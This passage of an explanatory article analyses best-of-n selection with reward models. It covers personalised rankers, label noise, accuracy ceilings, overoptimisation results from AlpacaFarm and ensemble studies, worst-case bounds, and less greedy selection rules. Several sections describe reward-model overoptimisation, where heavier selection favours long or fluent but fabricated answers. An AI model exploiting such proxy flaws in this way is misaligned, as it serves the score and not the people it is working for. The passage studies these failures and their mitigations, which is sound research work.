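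Twenty-eight volunteers each made 15 comparisons to fit the method to their tastes, then 15 more to test it. They preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. The test compared personalised answers only with the default, not with answers personalised for other people, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from individual taste and how much from changes that most people would have liked.

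Fifteen comparisons are also enough to run a knockout tournament among 16 summaries. This gives an editor the summary she likes best for one prompt, while a profile can be reused for every later prompt.

The larger requirement is the data for learning the basic scores. Shenfeld and colleagues needed many people's judgements of the same pairs, which PRISM doesn't have, so they used judgements from language models simulating users. The basic scores used with the volunteers were also learned from simulated users. Simulated users are easier to please. Each had two fixed traits, and after ten comparisons the personalised answers won 83% of the time. Training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as much data to reach the same performance.

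Results for real people with separate models are much weaker. In *EXACT* (2026), reward models fitted to individual PRISM users, with about 20 comparisons each, predicted only 50% to 59% of their choices. If people agree on 72% of pairs and differ only in taste, a personal score has to predict about 79% of a user's choices before it selects better than an ideal panel. Using a score that predicts 59% of choices to select from 16 outputs would gain the user 0.49 standard deviations, less than half the gain from a random stranger's choice. The comparison is rough because real people's mistakes also lower the measured accuracy.

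Grouping people requires less data from each of them. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. All three are so close to guessing that the experiment provides little evidence about whether grouping works.

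A developer who selects with a personal score can still choose only from what the base model has written. If all 16 summaries are long, a reader who likes short ones gains little from having her own ranker. The developer may need to learn who wants what and also make the batch more varied. Personal selection could also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, a concern that Halpern and colleagues note. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a common standard may be better where truth or safety is at stake.

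A simpler option is to return more than one output and let the reader choose. When readers have two opposed tastes, showing both summaries satisfies everyone. In the three-way cycle, any two of the summaries give two thirds of readers their favourite and the remaining third their second choice. This method doesn't require readers' past judgements, but they have to read two summaries instead of one.

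## What changes when a reward model trained on human labels does the ranking?

A reward model can rank outputs better than any of the people who labelled its training data, because training averages out errors that vary from label to label. If annotators flip the true order at the same rate on every pair and agree with each other 80% of the time, a model that learned the true order would match a new label about 89% of the time. But some errors survive training, and the model then gives an overrated output the same inflated score every time. The more outputs it ranks, the more likely an overrated one is to come first.

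### How training averages out errors

Suppose the editor's colleagues label several thousand pairs of summaries, one label per pair, and she trains a reward model on the results. Many pairs show the same contrast, such as a summary that covers the article's main point beside one that misses it. If each label is wrong with probability 11.3%, the chance that a majority of nine such labels favours the wrong kind of summary is under 0.2%. A reward model scores summaries by features that many of them share, so fitting it to the labels in effect takes a majority vote across similar pairs.

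One annotator's persistent errors average out if other people label similar pairs, as they do on a panel, but shared errors remain. If most annotators overrate long summaries, more labels only make the model reproduce that bias more precisely.

With unlimited data, constant flips leave the order intact. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by the share of comparisons they win, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. An output at percentile u of the base model's range wins a share of

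(1 − ε)u + ε(1 − u) = ε + (1 − 2ε)u

which rises with u as long as ε is below a half. Noise makes the slope shallower but can't reverse it.

The shallower slope means the reward model is less confident in its choices. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that randomly swapping training labels left reward models' accuracy steady up to a point, but changed the probabilities they assigned to their choices. If 11.3% of labels are already wrong, swapping 30% at random should lower a well-calibrated model's confidence from 89% to 65%. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so lower confidence does not by itself reduce the gain.

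*Learning to summarize from human feedback* relied on averaging of this kind. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if labels flip at a constant rate, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

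Developers also collect labels by having someone pick the best of N outputs and pairing the winner with another output. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove that a model fitted to such pairs learns the true order if the picker never errs and the rejected output is drawn independently. The model's score for an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of being the winner to its probability of being a single draw. The model should therefore also learn the true order from noisy picks, as long as better outputs are more likely to win, but the proof doesn't cover that case. A larger N makes each label more informative, but mid-quality outputs are then rarely compared, so they recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating outputs is the main constraint.

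Real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit individual labels instead of the pattern behind them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models that memorise wrong labels in this way. A model that memorises a wrong label doesn't average it with the labels on other pairs, so the error remains.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

The accuracy that developers report for a reward model is usually the share of held-out human labels it reproduces, and some of those labels are wrong. If the model orders a share r of pairs correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators', constant flips distort its accuracy just as they distort a measured win rate:

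measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

A perfect model therefore scores only 1 − ε, and at the same agreement rate its score is lower still under the Thurstone model.

| Agreement rate | Ceiling, constant flips | Ceiling, Thurstone | True accuracy of a model that measures 65%, constant flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.7% | 85.6% | 69% |
| 75% | 85.4% | 81.8% | 71% |
| 72% | 83.2% | 79.4% | 73% |
| 63% | 75.5% | 71.7% | 79% |

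The agreement rate is the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy only in the extreme case where annotators guess on some pairs and never err on the rest. It is still a benchmark, because putting a typical annotator's own accuracy, r = 1 − ε, into the formula gives exactly the agreement rate. A reward model therefore ranks better than a typical annotator if its measured accuracy is above the agreement rate, and worse if it is below. The same test works under the Thurstone model.

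Many reward models order pairs less accurately than a single human labeller. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports a model with 1.3 billion parameters that matched 64.8% of the human labels in the summarisation data, where labellers matched each other 72% of the time. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, the model ordered about 72% of pairs correctly and a single labeller about 83%. The comparison is rough because the two agreement rates come from different subsets of the data.

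In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested many more models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. On the harder prompts, the best reward model matched 66.6% of votes, and the best panel of language-model judges matched 68.6%. If two voters would agree on 72% of these pairs, both matched the votes less often than a second voter would. Checking that assumption would require a second vote on each pair.

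The test also assumes independent errors, so a model that has learned the voters' biases gets credit for reproducing their mistakes. In the same data, a baseline that rewards only length matched 59.8% of votes on the harder prompts, a higher rate than five of the trained reward models achieved. When one answer was verifiably correct and the other wrong, the baseline chose the correct one only 46% of the time.

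### What happens when researchers add noise to the labels

Accuracy on ordinary pairs falls slowly as labels get worse. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the resulting data. RewardBench and RM-Bench are standard tests of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
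|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The first row is close to the result without added noise. A random label is right about half the time, so the middle row is equivalent to flipping about a quarter of the labels, on top of whatever errors they already contained.

These tests show how a model ranks two answers, which may be a poor guide to how it chooses among hundreds. Two 2023 projects tested large n directly. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which language models stand in for human labellers, and compared it with real crowdworkers. When reward models learned from human labels, the win rate rose as the researchers optimised harder (for best-of-n, by drawing more samples) and eventually fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

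A single GPT-4 labeller agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Its labels were very consistent, and reward models trained on them showed no such fall. The fall returned when Dubois and colleagues used 13 varied simulated labellers and flipped 25% of their labels. Flipping labels seemed to be enough to cause the fall, though it was strongest when the labellers also varied. They suspect that variability in human labels degrades the reward model, and the experiment supports this.

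When a reward model trained on human labels ranked the samples, best-of-n beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about 51% of the time, compared with 44% for the base model. Dubois and colleagues report win rates of 50.7% with 1,024 samples in one place and 51% with 16 samples in another. If both figures are right, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 1,024 did not improve the win rate.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of seven billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices for 46,000 prompts, once with every label correct and once with 25% flipped, then used them to rank up to 12,500 answers per prompt. In results averaged over several of the smaller models, overoptimisation was hard to observe without flipped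 labels, even at n = 12,500. With flipped labels, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then declined as n increased.

Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels because human annotators disagree on about a quarter of pairs. But if every label is equally likely to be flipped, that much disagreement means only 14.6% of labels are wrong, and flipping 25% simulates annotators who agree only 62.5% of the time. Their noisy condition is therefore harsher than they intended, although it is about right for the overall verdicts in *Safe RLHF*.

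They also tested ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. Averaging the five scores improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero is arbitrary, so win rates give a clearer comparison. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the response with the highest average score beat a single model's choice 57.8% of the time for models with 44 million parameters and 72.3% of the time for models with 1.3 billion.

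All five models were trained on the same wrong labels, so the ensemble can only have removed errors that came from the randomness of training. This may be why averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. Taking the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among them avoided overoptimisation. However, for the 44-million-parameter models at n = 12,500, the win rates of these two methods were within a percentage point of the average's.

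*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) varied the amount of noise in a much larger experiment, with over 12,000 set-ups combining six base models and two datasets with different amounts and qualities of labelling. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, so their errors fell mostly on close pairs. At the six noise levels, 5% to 38% of the labels were wrong. Each reward model learned from 40,000 labels and then picked the best of 500 answers, which a gold model scored.

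In Sun and colleagues' experiments, results got worse as the label error rate rose. The usual Bradley–Terry fit did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, results declined less with a simpler method, which ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison. Human labels usually have error rates above 10%, which favours the classifier, but the experiments used small models on top of fixed text representations and didn't test labels from people.

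They also prove that a reward model which reproduces nearly all of the noisy labels must rank responses in nearly the true order. This guarantee is useless at human error rates. If 11.3% of labels are wrong, a perfect model reproduces only 88.7% of all the labels, and at that level the guaranteed minimum accuracy is below zero.

Sun and colleagues' most useful finding for best-of-n is that labeling pairs of answers to different prompts worked much better than labeling only pairs of middling answers to the same prompt, because the gaps in quality were larger. Two answers from one model to one prompt are often so similar that the label is mostly noise. Reward models trained only on the middling same-prompt pairs often failed to improve on the base model.

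*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) studied the same issue with human labels. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the summarisation data, selected by how much the annotators agreed, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the most disputed pairs was clearly the worst. The table shows how well each model's scores matched expert ratings of other summaries, measured by Kendall's tau.

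| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Gooding and Mansoor plausibly argue that pairs with high agreement are easy and teach a model superficial differences. But random pairs gave the highest average across the four columns, so the evidence for deliberately spreading agreement levels is weak, though there is strong evidence against training only on disputed pairs. Gooding and Mansoor used their models for reinforcement learning and did not test best-of-n, where the candidates resemble the disputed pairs more than the easy ones.

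### Why more samples expose the remaining errors

A trained reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so even errors caused by random label flips become systematic. Some of these errors depend on features that the base model can easily produce. In AlpacaFarm, where both crowdworkers and simulated labellers favoured longer answers, best-of-16 raised the average answer length from 278 characters to 570.

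Average accuracy can hide such weaknesses. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each pick preferred answers from 16 candidates per prompt, and trained a copy of the same chatbot on each model's picks. People then compared the chatbots in 12,190 votes. Four of the nine were rated no higher than the original. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories of prompt predicted these ratings better than its average accuracy did. Similarly, among the models Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimise, while some with better losses did.

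Sriraman and Block, in their paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, work out how much damage such errors can do. They describe a reward model by one number, ε_pw, the share of random pairs of base-model outputs that it puts in the wrong order (a tie on one side only counts as half an error). They then compare best-of-n with any other way of producing answers, called the comparator, such as a better language model. Both play against the base model, and the shortfall is the comparator's true win rate minus that of best-of-n. Up to a constant factor,

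shortfall ≤ n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + coverage term

The coverage term measures how much of the comparator's output is too rare in the base model to appear in n draws. It is the sum, over all outputs, of the comparator's probability minus M times the base model's, counting only positive differences, where M = n/log(1/ε_pw). It shrinks as n grows, while the first term grows.

The proof replaces the comparator with something that best-of-n can imitate:

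1. Cap the comparator, so that no output is more than M times as likely as under the base model. This changes its win rate by at most the coverage term.
2. Judge the capped comparator by the reward model's order instead of the true one. It produces no output more than M times as often as the base model, so it meets misordered pairs at most M times as often, and its win rate changes by at most M · ε_pw.
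3. Imitate the capped comparator by choosing among n draws from the base model. This fails with probability of about exp(−n/M). By the reward model's own scores, best-of-n does at least as well as any other choice from the same n draws.
4. Go back to the true order. The winner is one of n draws, and each has probability ε_pw of being misordered against the opponent, so the win rate changes by at most n · ε_pw.

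With M = n/log(1/ε_pw), the failure probability in step 3 is only about ε_pw, and the total stays within the stated bound.

Sriraman and Block also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For any method that can only draw outputs and look at their scores, there is a true order and a comparator for which the shortfall is at least of order M · ε_pw plus the coverage term for M, minimized over M. The proof uses a small set of outputs that are better than their scores indicate. The scores don't distinguish these outputs from others, so the method rarely returns one, while the comparator returns them often. With a well-chosen n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any such method can achieve. This result applies only to win rates. A small ε_pw doesn't limit the loss in average quality, since a rare misranked output could be disastrously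 bad.

The shortfall cannot exceed 1, so the upper bound guarantees nothing once n passes about 1/ε_pw. For a reward model that misorders 11.3% of pairs, this happens at nine outputs, or at about four if we include the logarithm and ignore the unknown constant. Step 4 gives a simpler guarantee with no unknown constant. By the reward model's own scores, its pick beats a fresh output with probability n/(n+1), so the true win rate is at least n/(n+1) − n · ε_pw. When ε_pw is 1%, this guarantees a win rate of 81% at n = 9, but less than 50% once n reaches about 48. When ε_pw is 11.3%, it does not guarantee 50% at any n.

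Random errors do far less damage than the worst case allows. Compare two reward models that both misorder 11.3% of pairs. The first makes normally distributed errors unrelated to quality. The second has the true order except for the 6% of outputs it scores highest, which are really the worst 6%, perhaps fluent summaries full of invented facts. These are their true win rates against a fresh output:

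| n | Perfect ranker | Normal errors | Worst 6% scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 92.2% | 37.3% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 97.4% | 6.4% |

The second model never does better than about 64%, and by n = 16 it is worse than choosing at random. Real reward models presumably fall between the two, and the only way to find out where is to have people judge the outputs the model selects at the intended n.

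### Choosing less greedily

Sriraman and Block propose a simple change to limit the damage. Instead of returning the output with the highest score, draw n outputs and return a random one from the top n/M, rounded up. With n = 16 and M = 4, the editor would get one of the four highest-scoring summaries. The shortfall is then at most of order

M · ε_pw + coverage term for M + 1/n

The number of samples, n, now appears only in the last term, so drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee. M sets how selective the rule is. When n is no larger than M, the rule is ordinary best-of-n.

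For the reward model that puts the worst 6% on top, choosing at random from the top third of a large batch gives a true win rate of 71%, which is better than best-of-n achieves with any number of samples. But the same rule would give only 83% with a perfect reward model. Choosing M well requires some idea of how bad the errors are. Sriraman and Block did not test any of this in experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers can tune n.

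Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a second, smaller network trained to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the base model. It predicts poorly for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest result. The penalty takes about as much computation as scoring each answer a second time.

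The researchers tested it with a three-billion-parameter language model on school-level maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
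| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak by three points. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, which is stronger evidence about that reward model than about the penalty. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line.

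All three benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, and on such problems it is reasonable to prefer a typical-looking answer. An editor choosing among summaries may want an unusual one. The best of a hundred summaries is unusual almost by definition, so a penalty for being unusual could remove it along with the flukes. The benchmarks can't reveal that loss because they give every correct answer the same score.
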